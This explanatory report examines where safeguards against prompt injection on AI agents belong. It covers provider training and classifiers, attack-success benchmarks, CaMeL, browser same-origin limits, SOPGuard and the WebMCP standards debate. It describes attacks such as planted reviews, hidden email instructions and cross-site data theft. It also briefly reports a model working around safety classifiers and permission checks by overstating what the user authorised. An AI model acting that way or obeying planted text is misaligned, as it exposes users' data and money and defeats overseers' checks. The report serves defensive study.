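An application can access the user's request, but the model interprets that request and every page and message the agent opens. This makes model providers natural candidates to own the safeguards that need judgement. In one recent benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts got past Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 only 1% of the time, but in another test of the model, more than half of an automated attacker's attempts succeeded.

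### The case for providers

Suppose the T-shirt shop's page tells visitors to "enter your postcode before choosing a delivery date". The instruction doesn't come from the user, but the agent has to follow it to finish the order. A planted review might tell visitors to "add a gift card before checking out", and a fixed rule would treat the two much the same. A model can compare both instructions with what the user asked for.

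A provider can also fix a weakness once for every product that uses its model, while the developers of a framework can fix only their own framework. Because many companies build on the same model, the provider can learn from attacks on all of them. Google, for example, catalogues new attacks found through internal and external programmes and uses them to update Gemini's defences in its office products.

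### Training and screening

Providers train models to give some text more authority than other text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described one method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then text from tools, such as web pages. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

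Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini in a similar way. An automated system generated realistic attacks designed to obtain sensitive information, and Gemini learned to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. According to SecurityWeek, the success rate of one type of attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, so the attack still worked more than half the time.

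OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a newer attacking model than the one that found the resignation-letter attack on Atlas. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play.

Providers also screen what goes into and comes out of the model. Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode then checks the actions the model proposes. Google also uses classifiers, removes suspicious web addresses, and asks users to confirm some actions. In Chrome, a second model checks the agent's actions.

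These checks are enforced safeguards, but classifiers make mistakes, as the one in auto mode did.

### What the newest tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) has unusually detailed results for Fable 5.1. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data or spending money. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked against several models.

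The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The figures for Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

Anthropic also reports tests in which Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and a browser test of its own with ten attempts per scenario:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
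|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are probes in the first three rows and auto mode in the browser test. Auto mode combines probes with the action classifier. Zero successes in 110 scenarios is a good result, but with a sample of that size, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3%. The browser attacks were also developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to Fable 5.1.

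In the first coding test, every successful attack went through an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic has a separate classifier that detects misuse in hacking, and when it blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The hacking safeguard had apparently weakened the protection against another danger, although the same fallback made little difference in the Gray Swan benchmark. The comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant to attack than it is, because it answered only requests that the hacking classifier had let through.

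OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones, which arrive through a tool. In August 2026, direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another model in the same family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, which means about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded.

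### Why the figures can't be compared

Similar results in the browser test, such as GPT-6 Sol's 2.9% and Fable 5.1's 2.64%, don't mean that two models are equally safe, because the result depends heavily on the attacker. When Gray Swan trained its coding attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, with the same 40 scenarios and no change to the model.

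Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in its coverage of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that without safeguards, attacks on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. A company that published only its single-attempt rate would look much better than one that published only its 200-attempt rate.

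Companies also test different things. Gray Swan's benchmark covers several kinds of harm, including destroyed data and unwanted payments. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an attack has to extract private information from conversations the attacker hasn't seen, which is harder than getting an improper response of any kind. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 tested known attacks, so its results can't be compared with those from GPT-Red either.

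Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison because it uses the same attacks on several companies' models. With 15 attempts, the strongest non-Anthropic model was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, since many of the attacks were tailored to them. The conditions still weren't identical, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' public services may have had them.

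### The limits of provider safeguards

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attack is easy to repeat. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At the 2.05% rate from the first coding test, that chance is about 98% for 200 attempts, so the attacker should have broken around 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke 18. Some tasks must therefore be much easier to attack than others, and the average is a poor guide to the risk in a customer's own task.

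Real attackers usually know less about their target than Gray Swan's attacker did, and repeated attempts may expose them. But an attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and needs only one of their agents to obey it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that adaptive attacks defeated many published defences, so good results against known attacks may not last.

Outsiders can test a provider's safeguards but can't inspect the training or classifiers behind them. Published test results can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labeled "without thinking" even though the models had used extended reasoning. Anthropic corrected this in September, but a customer reading the earlier cards could not have noticed the error.

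Protection also changes between versions, and sometimes it gets worse. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Fable 5.1, resisted the first coding attacker much better, holding the attacker's success rate to 0.3%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its new models less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's rules, and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. A company that builds an agent therefore has to repeat its own tests after each update.

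A provider has even less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Further training for an unrelated purpose might weaken a model's resistance to planted instructions. Whoever runs the model can also leave out the provider's classifiers, and releasing an improved version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Models sometimes get around safeguards even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's internal monitoring found its newest model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Even so, it is a reason not to make the same model responsible for both doing a task and enforcing the limits on it.

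### Separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that protects agents without relying on the model to recognise an attack. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

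Suppose a user asks for a medium T-shirt from the cheaper of two shops, for at most $25, sent to the address in Ana's last email. The first model might write this:

```
email   = last_email_from("ana@mail.example")
address = extract("postal address", email)
a       = get_price("shop-a.example", "T-shirt, M")
b       = get_price("shop-b.example", "T-shirt, M")
shop    = "shop-a.example" if a <= b else "shop-b.example"
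place_order(shop, "T-shirt, M", max_price=25, ship_to=address)
```

The `extract` line calls the second model. If Ana's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards messages and the second model can't add one. A planted product review can't change the plan either, since the first model never reads it.

The software also checks each action against a policy. A policy for `place_order` might accept a delivery address from the user or from Ana's email, but not from a shop's page. It might also let the shop receive the address but no other text from the user's inbox. If the first model's plan mistakenly copied a private email into the gift message, the software would stop the order.

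CaMeL doesn't ensure that the data is true. If someone has taken over Ana's account and sent a false address, the policy will accept it and the T-shirt will go to the attacker. A shop can also lie about its price to win the order.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text in a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone also has to write the policies, and the history of CSP suggests that developers in a hurry will write loose ones.

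Planning in advance reduces performance more when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the agent normally has to look at each screen before choosing the next click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026), the planner writes out the possible branches beforehand. This design kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with about 92% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. A misleading screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan.

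Some requests can't be planned this way. If the user says "do whatever Ana asks in her email", for example, the plan has to depend on the untrusted text. For requests that can be planned this way, a framework could use this design with models from any provider, because the software that runs the program makes the final decision.

### What could become a standard

A standards body could specify how to test a provider's model, even though it can't specify how to train it. The Gray Swan benchmark is an early attempt to share a test across companies. A fixed list of attacks would soon become outdated, just as OpenAI found that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests. Gray Swan therefore regularly holds new competitions and updates the benchmark with the results. A standard could set the procedure, such as who supplies new attacks and how many attempts attackers get, and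 let the attacks change.

Disclosure would be easier to agree on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both have a section on prompt injection, while Anthropic divides its results by the kind of work the agent does. Every company could be required to fill in a common table with the model version, task type, attacker, number of attempts and which safeguards were on. The table should also show how often a different model answered, because without this Fable 5.1's coding results would be very misleading.

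Providers could also agree on an order of priority for instructions. OpenAI put its Model Spec, which describes how its models should rank instructions, into the public domain in February 2025. That August it released open-weight models with a published message format that gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. Other providers can adopt these rules but are not required to.

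Even a shared order would depend on the framework to label each message correctly. If a framework pastes an attacker's product review into the user's message, the model will receive the review with the user's authority.

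## Can browsers enforce safeguards on agents?

A browser knows which site each page came from, so it can limit an agent without first recognising an attack. Google has built part of such a system into Chrome. But researchers who compared seven browser agents in early 2026 found wide differences in what the agents could read and do, and got one, OpenAI's Atlas, to pass data from one site to another.

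### How an agent undoes the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy keeps pages from different origins apart, which lets people have their bank's site open next to a hostile one. It dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (such as HTTPS), its host name and its port, a number that identifies a service on the server. `https://shop.example` and `http://shop.example` have different origins because their schemes differ, although a customer would consider them the same shop.

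The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user, who can copy an address from an email and paste it into a shop's order form. An agent does much the same when it reads the email, keeps the text in its history and later types it into the form. The browser does not block this because no script has crossed from one site to the other.

When a person pastes the address, the browser can assume they meant to. An agent may instead be following instructions planted in a review. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that the same-origin policy then protects the user only as well as the agent resists prompt injection. Browser makers spent decades making the separation between sites a fixed rule, but when an agent has access to all the sites, that separation is again only probable.

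### Chrome's design, step by step

Parker described Google's answer in December 2025, shortly before Chrome's agent became available. Suppose a user asks it to find Ana's address in a webmail account and send her a T-shirt from the cheaper of two shops. Under the full design, Chrome would handle the task like this:

1. A gating function decides which sites the task needs. It puts them into two sets, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. The user's bank is in neither.
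2. The planning model reads the permitted pages. Chrome leaves out frames from unrelated sites, such as an advertisement on a shop's page, so the model never receives their text.
3. A classifier checks every page for planted instructions while the model works, and Chrome blocks actions based on any it finds.
4. The model proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the cart. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the action with the user's request and can veto it. After a veto the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
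5. If the planner wants to open a new site, a variant of the critic first checks whether the site is relevant. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because a hijacked model could hide private data in an address.
6. Chrome asks the user to confirm sensitive sites and sign-ins, and the agent tries to pause before payments and messages.

Chrome's critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, and the gating function doesn't receive untrusted web content either, so text in a planted review can't reach them directly. This isolation comes partly from CaMeL, but CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, while Chrome's planner reads the pages and changes its plan as it goes.

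Only some of these safeguards are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same answer:

| Safeguard | How Chrome decides |
|---|---|
| Sets of permitted sites | A model judges which sites are relevant, and Chrome then enforces the list |
| Web addresses written by the model | Fixed check |
| Banking and medical sites | Fixed list |
| Saved passwords | Chrome asks the user |
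| Whether an action serves the request | Model |
| Purchases and messages | At least partly a model's judgement |
| Planted instructions | Classifier |

The sets limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but they are fairly coarse. To search a webmail account, the agent has to click and type, so Chrome would probably have to make the site writable, which would also let the agent write emails. The sets also wouldn't stop the agent from copying a private email into the shop's gift message, since both sites belong to the task. The critic might catch this, although Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner.

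Google first shipped only part of the design. The initial version tracked the sites where the agent could click and type, but not the separate set of sites it could only read. Parker said Google needed to see how the limits affected real tasks before it could find the right balance.

### What Google has changed since

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). In May, Google announced a version for Android phones that would start rolling out in late June (UC Today, *Google Brings Agentic AI Browsing to Android*, 2026).

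Most of the newer safeguards are for companies. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that a paid version of Chrome can apply an employer's data-loss rules to agents as well as people, so an agent can't export a file that its user isn't allowed to export. Administrators can also use the policies described in Google's *Gemini in Chrome* to list the sites where auto browse may or may not act. Chrome's browsing history now marks the background pages that the agent opened, which helps people reconstruct what the agent did but doesn't stop it from doing it.

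Berschadski describes the pause before payments more firmly than Parker did. Auto browse now "intentionally stops at critical junctures", and Chrome requires the user's approval. Berschadski does not say whether Chrome has become better at recognising a purchase, and does not mention the read-only set.

A source code file in Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, has switches for checking new sites and for hiding frames in the screenshots that the model receives. Another switch controls whether Chrome checks each new origin or each new site, a broader unit that usually treats `shop.example` and `help.shop.example` as one. Checking by site means fewer interruptions but lets the agent move between origins on the same site without a new check. The file shows that Google's engineers have built these options, but not which users have them.

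One switch turns on a "dark launch", in which Chrome checks with a server whether the agent may open a new site but logs the response without enforcing it. This is much like CSP's report-only mode, except that Google can run the trial across its own users and fix the problems itself, whereas with CSP each website does both.

### Seven agents, seven sets of limits

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the agents in late January and early February 2026. They built web pages with different facts about a fictional Alice. The main page said she liked cats, a frame from another site added horses, and a page in another tab added koalas. If an agent included horses when asked about Alice's favourite animals, it had read the frame. The researchers tried at least three times before recording that an agent didn't do something.

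They tested Atlas both with and without its agent mode, which lets it act on pages:

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Reads hidden password text | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | Asks to switch to agent mode |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
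| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, with auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

Copilot freely read other tabs but did not seem to detect frames, while Atlas in agent mode did the reverse. The agents that ignored frames from other sites also ignored frames from the same site, which the same-origin policy would have allowed. The agents did not seem to follow a common rule.

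Some limits come from how the product is built. Firefox, for instance, gives the model only the main page's text, and only after the user clicks a "Summarize page" button. Even a persuasive page can't make the model repeat the contents of a frame that the model never received. But Firefox's agent also can't fill in a form.

Other limits depend on the model. When a test page contained simple instructions for agents, Atlas in agent mode followed them, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The researchers weren't trying to develop sophisticated attacks, and a cleverer page might have succeeded against those three. They demonstrated data theft between sites only on Atlas, both from a frame to the page around it and in the opposite direction. For the other three, they showed that an attacker who fooled the model would have the access needed to steal data, but they did not measure how often attacks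 would fool it.

Claude for Chrome had the most power, because it is an extension that can run its own JavaScript in any page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be especially careful with it. They tested it with "Act without asking" turned on, so a user who kept the confirmations would have had more protection than the table shows.

The study also found a problem that can occur without planted instructions. Several agents combined facts from different sites in their memory, and Comet could list Alice's animals from pages the researchers had visited earlier. If a user had once opened a fake bank site, the agent might later give that site's phone number as the bank's. Even an agent that recognised the page as fake at the time might later be unable to trace the number to it.

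The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied in detail. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out but later declined the report too, according to the University of Washington. Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restricted, had partly funded the research.

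OpenAI's reason for declining implies that the missing separation between sites is a problem only once someone has fooled the model. That is a weak standard for a browser, because the same-origin policy is meant to protect users after they have opened a hostile page. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the policy to agents. The security company also reports that the affected vendors declined to coordinate disclosure with it.

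### A larger test, and a possible repair

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak data when a page contains planted instructions. In each run, the agent first handled private information on an imitation of a site such as a bank or pharmacy. It then did an ordinary task on a second imitation site, where an attacker had added text. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact targeted information into the second site.

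Atlas leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pairing of sites had only three runs, so the totals are more reliable than any single pairing. Atlas also leaked more often when the attacker controlled more of the page. It leaked in 29 of 30 runs on an imitation Google Form, where the attacker owned the whole page, but in 12 of 30 on an imitation of GitHub, where the attacker could only post text.

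When the researchers removed the planted text, the agents stopped leaking information between separate pages, but the open-source browser BrowserOS still leaked from frames. In a test where the user asked the agent to summarize a page and enter the summary in a text box there, BrowserOS included the private contents of a frame every time.

Wang and colleagues then added a safeguard called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It labels any text the agent reads with the origin of its page. If the agent combines or summarises several texts, the result inherits their labels. Before the agent types anything, SOPGuard compares the labels with the current site and, if they differ, asks the user for approval. Before the agent enters Ana's address at the shop, the user would see that text from the webmail site is going to the shop and could approve it.

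SOPGuard stopped every leak in the benchmark, had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agent completed, and increased running time by 2% to 6%. But it relies on the agent's own model to label each new sentence with the earlier texts it came from. The two stronger models' labels closely matched those of human reviewers, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 even with text from ten sites. A model that can misread a planted instruction could also mislabel a sentence, and the comparison would then give the wrong result.

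The browser could avoid this by labelling each new text with every site the agent has visited in the session. That would require no judgement, but it would produce many false alarms. Even with accurate labels, the browser would prompt the user for each legitimate transfer, which would add to approval fatigue.

Detecting the planted text wouldn't remove the need for such limits. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors, and none kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. One, WebSentinel, missed almost no attacks but flagged 6% to 44% of harmless pages, depending on the type of site. They did not test Google's classifier.

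### What browsers do well

Browsers have three practical advantages over the other candidates for enforcing safeguards on agents. They can read the address of every page and any click or text the agent is about to send to it. They also store the user's cookies and often their passwords, and they update automatically.

A browser can also show a confirmation outside the page, where the agent can't click it. This matters because *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that text planted on one page could lead browser agents to approve access on another site that the user's task never mentioned. The second site's consent prompt appeared on an ordinary page, where the agent answered it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend reserving some sensitive actions for real users through a secure interface.

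These advantages are greatest for rules about sites, passwords or addresses, and smaller for rules about purchases, because a browser can't reliably recognise a purchase. A site could help by describing its actions to the browser, which is part of the idea behind WebMCP, but a dishonest shop could describe them falsely.

Attackers can also reach agents through browser extensions. In September 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's extension. Limits on websites may do little against extensions the user has installed.

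### Agents that never open a browser

If the user's agent orders the T-shirt through the shop's MCP server, the order doesn't pass through a browser. Neither do the actions of an agent that runs on a company's server, works in a terminal or controls a native app. Attackers already target such agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, includes a case in which planted text led to the theft of credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent, none of which needs a browser to run.

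An agent may also switch routes within one task. It could compare prices in Chrome, where Google's site limits apply, and then place the order with a terminal command. Chrome could block a suspicious shop, but it couldn't stop the terminal from contacting the same shop. An operating system's sandbox or a company's network could block both routes, although neither would have as much information as the browser about the page or the user's login.

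### When the browser maker also sells the agent

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity each make a browser and an agent, so they can change the two together, as Google did when it built the critic into Chrome. But each extra prompt or blocked site makes a company's agent slower and less useful than a competitor's. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies are releasing these browsers under competitive pressure, before anyone has worked out how to make them safe.

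A browser's maker may not use its control over the browser to enforce safeguards on agents. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet continued on its own once a user had started a task, without the approval steps that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent used for sensitive operations. Perplexity had published research on prompt injection, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no documented sandboxing.

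A browser maker could also protect its own agent better than those of its competitors. A diagram in the documentation for Chromium's agent code shows requests reaching the browser's controls from Chrome's own Gemini panel, though the diagram is marked as not exhaustive. Claude for Chrome works through the extension system and has its own safeguards, such as blocking some sensitive sites. In the same copy of Chrome, Gemini may therefore ask for permission to open a bank's site while Claude refuses to open it.

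## What happened when WebMCP reached the W3C?

WebMCP lets a website describe its actions to agents, so an honest shop can tell a browser which action is a purchase. Engineers at Microsoft and Google published the proposal in August 2025. In late November 2026 it was still a community group draft, Apple's WebKit team opposed it, and the W3C's architecture reviewers had not decided. By then Shopify was adding it to many shops, and OpenAI had built it into ChatGPT's browser.

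### One shop page with two tools

To search a T-shirt shop today, an agent usually has to find the search box in the page's code or in a screenshot, type into it, find the button and read the results. With WebMCP, the shop lists its functions as tools and the agent calls them by name. In JavaScript, following the format in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a page with a search tool and a checkout tool might contain this:

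```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "searchProducts",
  description: "Search the shop's T-shirts by size.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { size: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["size"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async (input) => shop.search(input)
});

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "checkout",
  description: "Order the items in the cart.",
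  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { address: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["address"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false },
  execute: async (input) => shop.order(input)
});
```

Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. The agent gets the list of tools from the browser, and the model picks one and supplies the inputs. The browser then runs the shop's code from the `execute` line inside the page, with the user's login.

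The HTML version adds a few attributes to the forms that people already use:

```
<form toolname="searchProducts"
      tooldescription="Search the shop's T-shirts by size"
      toolautosubmit action="/search">
  <label>Size <input name="size" required></label>
  <button>Search</button>
</form>

<form toolname="checkout"
      tooldescription="Order the items in the cart"
      action="/order" method="post">
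  <label>Address <input name="address" required></label>
  <button>Place order</button>
</form>
```

Here the browser works out the inputs from the form's fields, as Klepper (2026) explains in *Declarative API*. The `toolautosubmit` attribute lets the agent submit the search by itself. The checkout form lacks this attribute, so the browser fills in the address and moves focus to the "Place order" button. The agent should then ask the user to check the form and press the button.

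WebMCP enforces some safeguards. According to Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* (2026), it works only in secure contexts, and a frame from another site can't register tools unless the page around it adds `allow="tools"`. An advertisement in such a frame therefore can't offer the agent a tool unless the shop's page allows it.

The safeguards against an unwanted purchase are weaker. `readOnlyHint` is advisory and has the same weakness as MCP's read-only hint. A site can also request a confirmation dialog before a sensitive action, but it is not required to.

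### From proposal to public trial

Three engineers from Microsoft and three from Google published the first explanation of WebMCP on 13 August 2025, according to *WebMCP, Web 문서를 읽는 AI 에이전트에게 사용 가능한 기능을 도구로 알려주는 웹* (2026). Dominic Farolino of Google later led the work on the specification. Kostiainen (2025), who chairs the Web Machine Learning Community Group, asked its participants to add WebMCP to their charter, a change that required two-thirds of the votes cast. On 2 October, Kostiainen reported that the new charter was in force.

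At the W3C's annual meetings that autumn, the community group discussed WebMCP with the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews how new features affect the web as a whole. The community group resolved to continue, according to minutes from W3C (2025).

On 9 February 2026, Google's engineers announced an early version of WebMCP for developers to test. Their notice, Chromestatus's *Ready for Developer Testing* (2026), has "No information provided" in the specification field. An early draft, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, has empty sections for security and accessibility.

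Tom Jones, a mailing list participant, replied within an hour that there had been no security review and predicted a "privacy nightmare". Johann Hofmann, replying for the WebMCP team, said that the community group was discussing security every two weeks and had separate notes on it. He added that this was an early prototype and not a plan to ship. Simone Onofri then put WebMCP on the agenda of the W3C's Security Interest Group.

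Notes from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group urged people to comment before "implementation momentum" made the design effectively permanent. The editors continued to change it. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several functions they removed or replaced from March onwards.

On 14 May the community group discussed plans for an early review by outside experts because of the strong interest in WebMCP, according to minutes from W3C (2026). The next day, Google's engineers asked to run an origin trial from Chrome 149 to Chrome 156, and a Chromium developer approved it three days later. In their request, Chromestatus's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the engineers estimated the finished feature would ship in Chrome 157 and promised to request a TAG review before then.

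The security section of that request states that agents "should implement safeguards" against prompt injection and against passing sensitive information between sites without the user's consent. It contains no requirement for the browser itself.

### WebKit's case for better HTML

On 11 June 2026 WebKit formally opposed WebMCP. Mike Wyrzykowski, who wrote WebKit's position, argued that if agents struggle with a site, its HTML has a gap, and the site should fix its HTML or its ARIA, a set of labels that tell screen readers what the parts of a page do. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes his view that an agent is "in effect, assistive technology" and that a site should not treat it differently.

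If a shop's "Place order" button is a picture without a label, a screen reader can't announce it properly and an agent may miss it. Adding a label helps both, while adding a `checkout` tool helps only the agent. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) points out that the proposal's own example, an `addToCart` tool, contacts the shop's server directly instead of using the page. Because agents' orders still go through, the shop may not notice that its button has no label.

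WebKit also doubted that tools would be as reliable as promised. A model still has to choose between them using descriptions that may be ambiguous or false. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's reply, which cites the specification's statement that there is "no guarantee" a tool does what it declares. According to Gustafson's *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, WebKit was also concerned about consent when tools act in a logged-in session with no tab open and nobody present.

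WebMCP's author at Google responded by asking whether WebKit would accept the proposal if it had only the HTML version and, if not, what would make the JavaScript version acceptable. The HTML version is closer to what WebKit wants, because a tool built from a form can't easily diverge from the form.

But *WebMCP's open question* points out that labels describe individual controls, such as a date picker or a passenger counter, and can't present a whole task, such as booking a family's flights, as one action. The article also mentions Léonie Watson, who chairs the W3C's board and uses a screen reader. She has described shopping for clothes by voice with an agent, which is close to the only way she has been able to do it independently. For her, an interface organised around tasks is itself an accessibility improvement.

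People who share WebKit's worry have suggested several compromises:

- *WebMCP's open question* would tie each JavaScript tool to a real control on the page. Software could check that the control exists, though not that it is any good.
- Gustafson would let a developer opt a form in and have the browser collect its existing labels, with separate text for agents only as a last resort.
- Valkhof (2026), in *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, would have browsers show a page's tools to people too, in a bar of "Page features".

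Valkhof builds software for testing WebMCP and likes the basic idea. His suggestion would let people see which tools a page offers, but it wouldn't repair an unlabelled button.

### Evidence on cost, speed and use

In a comment to the TAG on 6 August, Farolino (2026) asked reviewers who preferred improving HTML for evidence that this would be enough. He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had adopted MCP for similar work. He also noted that Apple's Siri controls Mac apps through App Intents, a system much like WebMCP's JavaScript version, even though Mac apps are known for good accessibility. The comparison is awkward for WebKit, Apple's browser engine, but Apple decides which apps its store distributes, while anyone can publish a website.

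The figures on cost and speed come mostly from people with an interest in WebMCP or from people nobody named:

| Source of the figures | Result for WebMCP compared with operating the page |
|---|---|
| "Independent developers", cited by Farolino without names | 3–8 times cheaper and 4–5 times faster |
| nekuda, a company that sells products in this field | About 5–10 times cheaper and 4–5 times faster |
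| Google and Microsoft, which proposed WebMCP | "Far better user experiences", with no figures |

Idan Levin posted nekuda's results in the review thread, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), with a link to the raw data so others can check them. The two sets of figures are similar, and it is plausible that one call takes less work than repeatedly reading a page and clicking. But as Farolino and Levin describe them, the tests compare tools with existing ways of operating a page. They don't measure how well an agent would do if someone first improved the page's HTML, which is WebKit's alternative.

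Levin argued that even with better HTML, an agent would still have to read the page, act and read again. He added that if HTML described whole actions with their inputs and effects, it would amount to WebMCP under another name. He also expected agents to be safer if they read less untrusted text. With WebMCP they may read less of the page, but the tool descriptions and results they read also come from the site.

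Two figures for HTML tool registrations in Chrome's trial differ by a factor of roughly 100. According to the minutes of a 5 August meeting between TAG members and the editors, Farolino said the trial had recorded "a couple million". The note-taker missed the other figure. In his written comment the next day, he gave about 20,000 registrations for HTML and more than 172 million for JavaScript. The written HTML figure is probably right, since the minutes are patchy and Web Platform DX's *Form-associated WebMCP attributes* puts the HTML version at about 0.000% of page loads.

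Even the written figures count registrations, not websites or calls by agents. A page with ten JavaScript tools would presumably add ten to the total every time someone opened it, whether or not an agent was involved. A few large platforms could therefore account for most of the 172 million. Shopify, where Yoav Weiss was deploying WebMCP during the trial, may be one of them.

The gap is still so large that developers in the trial evidently preferred JavaScript. Weiss told the TAG that Shopify's tools browse collections, manage orders, show product variants and search store policies, and that nobody could define HTML for every such action in advance. Marcos Cáceres, a TAG member who works at Apple, gave a different explanation, that JavaScript developers will use a JavaScript interface if given one. The JavaScript version also had a head start because the specification defined only that version.

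### Where do the safeguards belong?

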